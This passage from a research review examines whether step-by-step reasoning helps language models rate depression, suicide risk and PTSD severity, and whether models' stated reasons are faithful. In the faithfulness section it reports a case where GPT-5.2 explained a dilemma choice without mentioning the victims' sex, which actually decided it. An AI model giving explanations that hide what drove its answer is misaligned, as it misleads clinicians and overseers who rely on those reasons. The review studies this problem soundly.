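The messages may also have been too easy to show any benefit from reasoning. Kim and colleagues chose positive examples that contained a word linked to depression or anxiety and negative examples that did not, so a simple keyword search might have done very well. They also tested the models on 39 harder messages, many of which contained such a word but did not, in two psychiatrists' judgement, show depression or anxiety. DeepSeek R1 had an F1 of 0.84 on these, while five other models, including o1 and Llama 3.1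 405B, scored between 0.52 and 0.70. Reasoning may have helped R1 to avoid relying on keywords, but it did not help o1 in the same way, and 39 messages is a very small sample.

Kim and colleagues also tested different prompts on each model, including one with a "persona", an instruction to act as a psychiatrist and think step by step. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the persona lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.06 in three models and raised it by 0.03 in Gemini Pro 1.5. Because the persona changed several things at once, the step-by-step instruction may not have contributed to either result.

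Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, provides the missing comparison for depression severity. (This is not the Chen who worked on Diagnosis of Thought.) He ran three models with their hidden reasoning turned off, first with a direct prompt and then with one that asked them to reason about symptoms before choosing a label. He tested them on 706 posts from DepSeverity and 706 from DepSign, a collection of mental-health forum posts labelled not depressed, moderate or severe.

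| Dataset and model | Weighted kappa, direct | Weighted kappa, chain-of-thought | Severe posts missed, direct | Severe posts missed, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepSeverity: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.288 | 0.340 | 29 of 56 | 34 of 56 |
| DepSeverity: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.219 | 0.504 | 16 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| DepSeverity: Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.299 | 0.462 | 33 of 56 | 41 of 56 |
| DepSign: Qwen3.5-9B | 0.162 | 0.112 | 13 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
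| DepSign: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.109 | 0.228 | 9 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| DepSign: Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.151 | 0.220 | 17 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

In the kappa columns, reasoning improved agreement in five of the six comparisons, which is evidence against the sceptics. Chen attributes the gain to a fault in the direct answers, which rated 47% to 77% of posts as more severe than their reference labels. With reasoning, the two larger models did this much less often. He notes that Patil and Gedhu found the opposite on DepSeverity, and suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on how closely the direct prompt's severity ratings match the reference labels. That could also explain why Krishnan and colleagues found harm. Their direct prompt defined every level, and Haiku's errors with it were mostly one level off, so reasoning had less to correct.

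The last two columns are evidence against using reasoning for screening. In the same five comparisons where kappa rose, the model missed more of the severe posts when it reasoned first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 40 of the 56 severe posts in DepSeverity when it answered directly and only 14 when it reasoned first. Weighted kappa still rose because severe posts make up only 7% to 8% of each dataset, so correcting the model's many overestimates raised the score more than missing severe posts lowered it. However, only a third of that model's labels were correct when it answered directly.

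Some of the misses in DepSeverity may be due to errors in the reference labels. Chen, who is not a clinician, rated 100 DepSeverity posts by clinical criteria and found no depressive content in 13 of the 25 labelled severe. But his ratings agreed better with the labels in DepSign, where reasoning added seven misses for DeepSeek and two for Claude.

### Models trained to reason

Proponents can reply that a step-by-step instruction is a poor test of newer reasoning models. Training may have taught these models to follow a rubric where an ordinary chat model rambles.

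Krishnan and colleagues tested one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the direct prompt. On the Reddit posts, it scored a macro F1 of 0.505 and a weighted kappa of 0.631, about the same as the older GPT-4o (0.509 and 0.625) and below Haiku answering directly (0.562 and 0.696). On the short statements, it beat all the other models on every reported measure, with an accuracy of 0.795 and a weighted kappa of 0.896. GPT-5.5 thus had no advantage on long posts, which counts against the proponents' reply, but built-in reasoning may have helped on short ones. Krishnan and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so both results could come from other differences between the models.

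Better-controlled evidence from other kinds of text gives the reply more support. Wu and colleagues tested several models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, whose built-in reasoning users can switch on or off. When asked for only the answer, Qwen3-8B averaged 40.0 across the clinical tasks with reasoning on and 33.9 with it off. Adding a step-by-step instruction with reasoning on lowered the score to 37.1. Most of the losses in the study therefore came from adding the instruction, and they don't show whether built-in reasoning helps.

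Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, found a similar split. They had models read what 1,437 people said in recorded interviews and predict their scores on a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder. Telling ordinary models to "think step by step" had mixed effects. It reduced the mean error of the largest Llama model from 13.80 to 11.35 points but slightly increased the error of the 70-billion-parameter version, which was more accurate without the prompt. Having reasoning models reason more worked better. OpenAI's o3-mini had a mean error of 9.56 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 8.23 at its highest, where it wrote about five times as much reasoning. GPT-5 improved less, from 8.18 to 7.72. Both comparisons are between less and more reasoning, so they don't show how either model would do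 with none.

More reasoning did not help consistently in high-risk mental-health conversations. *K-Bench* (2026) made 30 comparisons across 15 models, each time testing the same model at its baseline reasoning setting and at a higher one. The higher setting improved the score for handling risk in nine comparisons and lowered it in 21, with an average change of −0.58 points. The average loss is small, and the benchmark tests conversation, which is a different skill from labelling a post.

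## Whether the gain comes from the reasoning or from something else in the prompt

Most of the prompts in these studies added more than reasoning. Teng and colleagues' four stages added PHQ-8 guidelines and a list of emotions and causes. Few-shot chain-of-thought adds worked examples, and self-consistency adds repeated sampling. Krishnan and colleagues used the same rubric in both prompts, but the four questions in the chain-of-thought version also restate the rubric's main distinctions in a fixed order. Any of these additions could be the reason the labels get better or worse.

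Researchers can also drop an instruction when they rewrite a prompt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues (2025) had models score interviews for the eight PHQ-8 symptoms. Their direct prompt included a rule to score a symptom 0 unless the person clearly mentioned or implied it. Their chain-of-thought prompt omitted that rule and added an instruction to consider how often and how strongly each symptom occurred. The father in the invented post doesn't mention food, so a model with the rule should score his appetite 0, while a model without it might guess from his tiredness.

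### Crossing criteria with reasoning

Researchers could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of clinical criteria by giving one model the same posts under four prompts:

| | Label only | Reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|
| **No criteria** | "Rate this post's suicide risk from a to d." | The same question, then "Think step by step." |
| **Criteria** | The question with a definition of each level | The question with the definitions, then "Think step by step." |

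To measure what reasoning adds, a study can compare two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for it. The same method works for the criteria. If reasoning helps only when the prompt lacks the criteria, it is probably making up for their absence. A study that only compares a prompt with neither to a prompt with both can't separate the two effects.

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. It used 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients, which trained raters scored on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a ten-item scale with 0 to 6 points per item. The study tested a standard and a reasoning variant of Alibaba's Qwen 3 Next, with and without definitions of each item and its severity levels, and with and without example excerpts that explained a rating. The table gives the mean absolute error per item.

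| What the prompt contained | Standard variant | Reasoning variant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither definitions nor examples | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| Examples only | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Definitions only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 0.18 with the bare prompt, but by only about 0.03 when the prompt included definitions. With both definitions and examples, the standard variant was very slightly better than the reasoning one. Definitions without reasoning gave a slightly lower error (0.94) than reasoning without definitions (0.97). Either one alone could produce most of the improvement, and adding the other helped little.

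This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one model and from clinical interviews, not online posts. "Reasoning" also refers to a variant trained to reason, not a standard model told to think step by step. That training may have caused other differences between the two variants.

### Learning the scale

In their study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), Kaliosis and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of including or omitting subscale definitions and step-by-step reasoning. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 predict scores on the questionnaire's four subscales, then added the scores up. With no background information, the model's mean error was 13.91 points. Defining the subscales reduced the error to 10.95, and adding "think step by step" to the definitions raised it to 11.59. They did not test step-by-step reasoning without definitions,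 where Kebe and colleagues' result suggests there would be a gain.

The definitions helped mostly by moving the predicted scores to the right level on the scale. The ordinary correlation between predicted and reported scores, which a shift in level doesn't change, rose only from 0.407 to 0.426. When Kaliosis and colleagues adjusted the predictions to bring their distribution closer to that of the reported scores, the three errors were almost the same, at 8.50 with no background, 8.25 with definitions, and 8.55 with definitions and step-by-step reasoning.

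Telling the model how scores were distributed in the study worked even better than defining the subscales, with an error of 9.62 before any adjustment. When the model predicted a single total instead of four subscales, the same information cut its error from 11.02 to 7.80. None of these improvements required written reasoning. They are consistent with Chen's explanation that reasoning improved his results by correcting inflated severity ratings.

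More background did not always help, however. Giving the model the interview questions raised its error on the subscale task from 13.91 to 16.77.

Kaliosis and colleagues' results for reasoning effort are harder to explain as a correction of the scale. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased its correlation from 0.388 to 0.422 and reduced its error. Both changes were statistically significant, so the additional reasoning helped the model rank people by severity as well as place them on the scale. GPT-5's smaller improvement was not significant on either measure.

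### Criteria and examples without reasoning

If the criteria in a prompt account for much of the gain, they should also help a model that writes no reasoning. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, using single sentences from Reddit. Eight small models had to decide whether each sentence showed evidence of each of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, and could answer only "YES" or "NO".

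A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, first received up to 15 sentences that showed a symptom and an equal number that did not. It turned them into a short guideline with a central question, patterns that do and do not count as evidence, typical vocabulary and borderline cases. Under a guideline for loss of pleasure, for example, "I used to love five-a-side" might count only if the writer no longer enjoys it. The smaller models then received the guideline with each new sentence.

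The guidelines raised weighted F1 for six of the eight models compared with a zero-shot prompt that gave only the symptom's name and definition. The best result came from Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 0.267 to 0.389. Its F1 for loss of pleasure rose from 0.154 to 0.508. Proponents of chain-of-thought prompting expect written reasoning steps to help catch indirect symptoms like loss of pleasure, but here a better description of the symptom improved detection without those steps.

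Bao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the larger model that wrote the guidelines. The guidelines helped much less on a second dataset, where Gemma 3 4B's average F1 for depression symptoms was 0.598 with them and 0.594 without. No model in the study wrote reasoning before answering, so the results can't show whether adding reasoning to the guidelines would have helped.

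All eight models scored lower when given labelled sentences directly instead of guidelines based on them. Gemma 3 4B's false positives rose from 421 to 1,708.

Examples had the opposite effect in Krishnan and colleagues' study of suicide risk. They set aside 64 of their 516 Reddit posts as possible examples and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 452. Each example was a post and a single letter for its risk level, with no reasoning.

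| Measure | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.698 | 0.769 (32 examples) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.529 | 0.440 (32 examples) |
| Accuracy | 0.597 | 0.648 (best near 32 examples) |
| Macro F1 | 0.555 | 0.567 (64 examples) |

The examples helped the model rank posts by severity more accurately, but macro F1 hardly changed, so the extra correct labels were probably mostly in the larger classes. Prompts with examples cost $1.52 per thousand posts, and chain-of-thought prompts cost $3.15.

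In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who led *Mental-R1*) tested more than 40 models on segments of Chinese group chats about suicide. While building the dataset, they wrote step-by-step prompts to find coded words for suicide and to have models label risk. In their tests, they varied the examples, keywords and surrounding conversation, but did not compare prompts with and without reasoning.

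The study comes closest to such a comparison with two DeepSeek models of the same size, the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary V3. R1 had a macro F1 of 71.5 without examples and 74.1 with them, while V3 had 70.6 and 75.1. The study is more informative about the effect of examples. Adding three per risk level raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 50.1 to 62.8 but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 70.2 to 62.5.

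The effect of examples alone therefore ranges from a large gain to a large loss. A study that compares few-shot chain-of-thought with a zero-shot direct question could find either result even if the reasoning had no effect.

### Smaller questions, larger models and longer reasoning

Many chain-of-thought prompts also divide one large question into several small ones. Kebe and colleagues tested the effect of this division by obtaining MADRS totals in two ways. In one, the model read the whole interview and gave a total out of 60. In the other, it scored the ten items in separate requests, and a program added the scores.

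All 25 models had a lower error when they scored the items separately than when they gave a total. The error fell from 5.53 points to 3.80 for the standard model Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 6.80 to 3.78 for the reasoning model GPT OSS 120B. When asked for a total, reasoning models often scored the items and added them up in their reasoning, but they were still less accurate than when they answered ten separate requests.

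The separate requests had other advantages, because each included a full definition of its item and only the relevant part of the interview. Some reasoning models also reached their output limit on a long interview before giving a score, and Kebe and colleagues counted each missing total as an error of 60 points. For QwQ 32B, about 35 missing totals in each run account for nearly 4 points of its 21-point average error.

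Differences in model size can also distort comparisons. Kebe and colleagues report an average error per item of 0.87 for standard models and 0.99 for reasoning models. But the reasoning group includes three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, while the smallest standard model has 7 billion. Without those three, the reasoning average falls to 0.90, which removes most of the gap. Larger models made smaller errors in both groups.

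Patients and items that typically led to long reasoning had higher errors, probably because they were harder to score. For the same patient and item, longer reasoning than usual went with lower error. Neither result shows that length itself affects accuracy, because nobody set the length at random. The same limit applies to Wu and colleagues' study, where longer reasoning went with larger losses.

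### When a gain could be chance

Even perfectly matched prompts can produce a misleading result if the test set is small. Suppose a model labels 56 interviews, the number in Teng and colleagues' test set, first with a direct prompt and then with reasoning. Reasoning corrects six labels and changes two right ones to wrong. The model now labels four more interviews correctly, which raises its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

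McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. It leaves out the 48 interviews on which both prompts were right or both were wrong, since these don't favour either prompt. If reasoning made no real difference, each of the other eight would be as likely to favour one prompt as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of six or more heads in eight tosses is

(28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 37/256 ≈ 0.145

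where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight heads. Chance could just as easily have favoured the direct prompt, so the exact test doubles the result, giving p ≈ 0.29. In other words, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time even if reasoning had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant.

A p-value of 0.29 does not show that reasoning is useless. With three times as many interviews and the same proportions (18 classifications corrected and six made wrong), the gain would still be 7 points, but p would be about 0.02.

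McNemar's test applies to labels that are either right or wrong. For scores and counts, researchers can compare paired values with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal messages, uses McNemar's test for refusals and Wilcoxon's for counts of risky features.

Merzougui and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They tested on 47 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, an earlier version of the corpus that Teng and colleagues used. The table's counts of correct yes-or-no labels are calculated from the reported accuracy.

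| Model | Correct labels: direct | Correct labels: chain-of-thought | Macro F1: direct | Macro F1: chain-of-thought | Mean error in PHQ-8 score: direct | Mean error in PHQ-8 score: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 38 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 36 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 3.45 | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 35 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 4.02 | 2.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 35 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.49 | 3.43 |
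| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 35 | 35 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.17 | 3.79 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash's macro F1 fell by 0.10, but the model got only two more interviews wrong. The largest change was for Mistral, which got three more wrong. Even if reasoning made three of Mistral's correct labels wrong and corrected none, the most uneven split that could produce this change, p would be 0.25. None of the five differences in correct labels could therefore be statistically significant.

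Llama's error in the PHQ-8 score fell by more than a point, to the lowest in the study, but its macro F1 also fell. Teng and colleagues' figures left this possibility open.

The other methods didn't consistently beat the direct prompt either. Merzougui and colleagues repeated their few-shot tests with different examples, and Mistral's macro F1 had a standard deviation of 0.12 across the runs, more than the difference between its scores with the direct and chain-of-thought prompts. The best fine-tuned system, a classifier trained on top of Mistral with only 107 interviews, reached 0.71, compared with 0.78 for Mistral with the direct prompt.

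Chance does not explain Krishnan and colleagues' main result, the loss of about 73 correct labels. Even in the least favourable case, where the two prompts disagreed on as many posts as their accuracy scores allow, p would be about 0.001.

### Disagreement among annotators

Unreliable reference labels make a real gain look smaller. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task one reference label in ten is wrong, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model whose true accuracy is a would then have a measured accuracy of

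0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

The second term accounts for a model's mistakes that match mistaken reference labels. A perfect model would score 90%, and a true improvement from 80% to 90% would raise the measured score from 74% to 82%. If one label in five were wrong, the same improvement would raise the measured score by 6 points, and researchers would need nearly three times as many posts to detect it as with perfect labels. If annotators and models make the same mistakes, for example by reacting to the same keywords, a model's score could even fall when reasoning corrects its answers.

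Annotators in these studies disagreed with each other. When three psychiatrists rated 20 of Krishnan and colleagues' posts, each pair disagreed on the level of two or three. A prompt that changes the labels of a few percent of posts may only be moving them between levels that psychiatrists would dispute.

Clearer criteria helped human annotators too. In a pilot for *SuiChat-CN*, three psychology students labelled 300 chat segments, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two raters) was only 0.57. It rose to 0.73 after three rounds of work on the written guidelines and was between 0.84 and 0.88 in the main stage. Wang and colleagues then discarded segments on which the annotators could not reach a consensus. This made the remaining labels more reliable but also removed ambiguous cases, where careful reasoning might have made the most difference.

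### Which explanation fits best

The controlled comparisons suggest that reasoning helps mainly when the prompt leaves unclear how to use the scale. Kebe and colleagues found a clear gain from reasoning when the prompt had no definitions, but almost none when definitions were included. This could also explain Chen's gains and the lack of any gain on Krishnan and colleagues' Reddit posts. A developer with a good written rubric should therefore expect little improvement from adding "think step by step".

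This does not explain why reasoning made the classifications so much worse in Krishnan and colleagues' study. With definitions in the prompt, Kebe and colleagues found that reasoning made practically no difference, whereas Haiku's agreement with the psychiatrist fell sharply. The cause could be the long Reddit posts, the four added questions, the model, or the difference between prompted reasoning and reasoning learned in training.

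The o3-mini results also suggest that trained reasoning may do more than substitute for criteria in the prompt. Kaliosis and colleagues' main prompt appears to have included the subscale definitions, but more reasoning still improved the model's predictions.

None of these studies tested prompts with and without criteria for the risk levels, each with and without ordinary step-by-step reasoning, on online posts. Krishnan and colleagues say they would first add a prompt that mentions the risk scale without defining its levels, and that this would take one more run over the same 516 posts. They would also need to run that prompt with reasoning to complete the comparison. Reporting the severe cases that each of the four prompts missed would show whether criteria can correct inflated ratings without the missed cases that Chen found when models reasoned first.

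## The case for treating the stated reasons as an explanation

Even if written reasoning adds little accuracy once the prompt has a good rubric, clinicians may still want the reasons. If the model quotes "wake at four every morning" and "now I don't even want to go" from the invented father's post, a clinician knows which sentences to check, which she wouldn't know from the label "depressed" alone. If a reason has no basis in the post, she has grounds to doubt the label.

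This argument doesn't depend on the reasons being faithful. If the father wakes early and has lost interest in football, those facts are evidence of depression whether or not they influenced the model, and a clinician who finds them convincing can adopt the label on her own judgement. But they justify the label only for this post. To know whether the model would have labelled a mother differently, or how it will classify the next divorced patient, she needs reasons that describe how the model decides. Most studies of reasons in mental-health text have examined only whether they are good reasons for the label. The evidence that reasons describe how a model decides comes mainly from other kinds of data.

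### Matching what experts marked

In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had mental-health professionals annotate 1,017 social-media posts by highlighting phrases that expressed depression and marking which of 12 listed symptoms were present. Three models then judged whether each post showed signs of depression and cited phrases and symptoms to explain their judgments.

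Bolegave and Bhattacharya scored the explanations in three ways. Span recall is the share of the experts' phrases that appear in the explanation, allowing for slight paraphrase. Symptom F1 compares the symptoms the model named with those the experts ticked. GPT-4.1 rated each explanation's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 |
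| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with examples | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 |

The explanations included roughly half of what the experts highlighted, and at best a little over 60%. The coherence scores were almost perfect throughout, so they don't show which explanations left out more of the experts' evidence. GPT-4.1 also rated its own explanations in two of the five rows.

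A weakness of span recall is that it doesn't penalise a model for quoting too much, so a model that copied out the whole post would score 1. In one of the paper's sample outputs, GPT-4.1 quoted every clause of a post except "how am i supposed to fix it". This included all five of the experts' phrases, but a clinician would have learned very little from it about where to look. GPT-4.1 also named four of the five symptoms the experts had ticked, missed difficulty concentrating, and added two they had not ticked, fatigue and loss of interest.

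An older system quoted more selectively. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained small language models to label Reddit posts for signs of depressive symptoms and copy out the words that showed them, usually a single short passage. Two psychologists and a speech therapist then judged whether 209 passages from one of the best models were relevant, meaning that they gave evidence of a symptom.

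The three experts found 73%, 53% and 77% of the passages relevant. All three accepted 86 passages and all three rejected 25. They disagreed on the other 98, nearly half, even though they had attended training sessions together to agree on the criteria. Matching expert judgement is therefore a loose standard, since one expert may accept a passage that another rejects.

### Checking claims one by one

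Free-form reasons contain inferences as well as quotations, and a reader has to check both. In their study of post-traumatic stress disorder, Kaliosis and colleagues had three trained graduate students examine the reasons that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave for its severity scores on 50 interview transcripts. For each of the 359 claims in those reasons, the students judged whether the interviewee's words supported it and whether the model's inference was correct.

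By majority vote, the person had directly mentioned 88.9% of the claims, and another 6.4% were reasonable to infer, so the transcripts supported 95.3%. The students judged 11.4% of the inferences incorrect, which is about 41 claims, or nearly one per transcript. A clinician who relied on these reasons without checking them would therefore often accept an error.

The students agreed less than their raw agreement suggests. Any two of them gave the same answer about support 94.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.424. The formula is

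α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. With Dₒ at 0.052, an alpha of 0.424 implies that Dₑ was about 0.09. In other words, students who answered at random, but chose "not supported" equally rarely, would still have agreed about 91% of the time. The students clearly thought that most claims had support, but they often disagreed about which ones did not. Alpha for the correctness of the inferences was somewhat higher, at 0.575.

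Kaliosis and colleagues had also planned to ask whether each claim overstated or understated the person's severity, but they dropped this question after a pilot because agreement was close to chance (alpha of 0.038). It was the question most closely tied to the model's task of scoring severity. A model can correctly report that someone has nightmares and still give them far too much weight. Well-supported claims evidently do not guarantee an accurate score. With the same background information in the prompt, Llama's scores correlated at only 0.40 to 0.47 with people's own questionnaire scores, depending on whether it predicted subscales or a single total.

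### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Bolegave and Bhattacharya use the word "faithfulness" for span recall, and Kaliosis and colleagues use it for their annotation of claims. But span recall measures plausibility and the annotation measures grounding, so neither shows what caused the label. Kaliosis and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their study does not address how the models arrive at their predictions.

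In a 2024 paper, Bao and colleagues compared two versions of their system. In one, a single model labelled the post and quoted the evidence. In the other, one model chose the label and a second, separately trained model picked out the quotations. The second model was given only the post, so it had no information about why the first had chosen the label. Yet the two versions matched the human-marked passages equally well. Averaged over five combinations of training and test data, each scored 0.53 on ROUGE-L, which compares sequences of words, and 0.40 on token F1, which compares individual words. Since these measures gave the same scores to a model's own reasons and to quotations chosen by a separate model, they can't show that the reasons are faithful.

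Ji and colleagues, who had already objected in 2023 to calling such systems interpretable, also warned that the explanations may be hallucinated. They would rather have the decision made by a method whose workings people can understand, and use the language model as its interface for clinicians and patients. They draw a comparison with the PHQ-9, where anyone can trace the total score back to nine answers.

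That would settle the question of faithfulness, but a questionnaire can't be used to analyze the father's post, and language models are attractive because they can. Ji and colleagues also asked for human experts to check generated explanations against the evidence, as the annotation studies do. Their objection therefore applies more to what the annotation researchers called their measurements than to the measurements themselves.

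### Predicting the model's next answer

If a model's stated reasons describe how it classifies posts, they should help a reader predict its other classifications. Suppose a model's stated reasons for labelling the father "depressed" are his early waking and loss of interest. A reader would then expect the same label for a mother who wrote the same post, and perhaps a different one for a father who slept well and still enjoyed football. If readers predict the model's answers more accurately with the reasons than without them, the reasons contain information about the model.

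Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a given age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will say about a second case that differs in one or two details.
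3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. If explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 80 in 100 to 86, they have removed 6 of 20 errors, and the score is 30%. A score of 0 means that the explanations did not help, and a negative score means that they misled the observer.

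Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives scores of 11.0% to 36.5%. In an online summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe this as correcting up to a third of the observers' errors.

Earlier work was less encouraging. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study which found that people considered models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped to predict the models' answers. It also warns that people may base such predictions on their own general knowledge and ignore the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' comparison largely deals with this problem, because observers can use their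 general knowledge whether or not they see the explanation.

The gain is an average, and some explanations misled the observers. Across the ten models for which the paper gives figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five observers with the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained, without mentioning sex, that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

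That example may not be typical. When Mayne and colleagues studied income predictions, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. They conclude that most of the failures came from the model's difficulty in describing how it used relevant details rather than from concealing social bias.

The explanations also left out a lot that an observer could in principle have predicted. Models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues ran the questions repeatedly on two models and estimated that a perfect observer could have scored 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35% for both.

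None of the data were posts or interviews about mental health. Most of the cases were short descriptions built from tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and the rest were moral dilemmas like the one above. Results varied widely, with an average score of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Unlike these cases, a Reddit post about suicidal thoughts has no fixed list of features, and changing one sentence can change the meaning of the next. Researchers would need to run the test on pairs of real or carefully edited posts to learn how well it carries over.

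### Borrowed explanations

An observer might do better with any sensible explanation, even one unrelated to how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanations | With another model's explanations | Difference in points |
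|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences don't always match the other two columns exactly because of rounding.)

A model's own explanations worked better in all five families, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all excluded zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The Gemma models do not reason before answering, so their advantage can't come from looking back at hidden reasoning. The researchers accept that models might instead have learned facts about their own habits in training, without being able to observe a particular decision.

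The advantage of a model's own explanations is small, though. Borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to how the answer was reached. Models from different companies may well weigh chest pain or blood sugar in similar ways, so one model's account of its criteria could partly describe another's. The source of an explanation matters little to a clinician who only wants to anticipate the next label. But the claim that a model is reporting on its own decision rests on the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, not on the third of errors corrected.

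That figure concerns only whether an explanation accurately describes a decision. In their summary, Mayne and colleagues distinguish this from whether writing the explanation helped cause the decision, which they did not test. They argue that accurate description is what will matter as models improve, because stronger models can do more of their reasoning before writing anything.

### Reading reasons as clues

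Researchers can also learn from stated reasons without assuming that they are faithful. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) did this with 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including fathers, veterans and non-binary people. Human raters judged whether each writer showed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress. Some raters belonged to the community and knew where the post came from, while others were outsiders who saw only the text.

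Compared with the community's own ratings, three families of open models overestimated distress more often than they underestimated it. Olmo 3 overestimated it in 42% of posts and underestimated it in 4%. The figures were 33% and 7% for Ministral 3, and 23% and 15% for Qwen 3. The outsiders' ratings erred almost equally in both directions (18% and 19%), so lacking a member's view of the community does not fully explain the models' errors.

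Aquilina and colleagues read the written reasoning of two models, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3-30B-A3B, to find out what might be going wrong. They warned that such text may not reflect how a model decides and called their analysis exploratory. Two patterns dominated the overestimates. In "salient-phrase anchoring", the reasoning went straight from an emotionally loaded phrase to a severity level, with no account of the story around it. In "impairment over-inference", the reasoning included a claim that distress was disrupting the writer's life when the post contained no such statement.

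An example in the instructions for raters shows how the second error could arise. Someone writes that they are a bit anxious about finals but will be fine after some sleep, which counts as mild. A model that mistook the mention of sleep for a sign of insomnia could justify rating the same statement as moderate under those instructions.

When the prompt named the community and gave examples, the model applied the severity criteria more strictly in its reasoning and more often treated distress as normal for the group. Its ratings changed in the same direction. Overestimates became less common in all six communities, but underestimates rose, from 8% to 17% of posts in the women's forum r/TwoXChromosomes. Comparing the model's labels with the human ratings is enough to establish that shift. The reasoning only suggests why it happened, but it is specific enough to test, for instance by adding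 a loaded phrase to a post about a minor worry.

Aquilina and colleagues are not always this cautious. For future work, they recommend training models on reasons written by community members because, they say, the errors they found are "reasoning failures rather than labeling noise". That conclusion holds only if the written reasoning influenced the ratings, which they had declined to assume. A model that overrated a post for some other reason could have written the same text about a loaded phrase to justify its answer.

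## Tests that remove or change the symptoms in the post

If a model's stated reason for labelling a post "depressed" is that the writer wakes early, researchers can delete that detail and have the model label the post again. If the label or its probability changes, the detail probably mattered, and if neither changes, the model may have relied on something else. This test gives evidence about what caused the label, which comparing the model's reasons with what experts marked does not. Nearly all results so far come from medical exam questions and general text, not mental-health posts.

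A shorter version of the invented father's post shows how the tests work:

> I'm a dad of two. Since the divorce I wake at four every morning and can't get back to sleep. I used to love five-a-side and now I don't even want to go. I'm just so tired.
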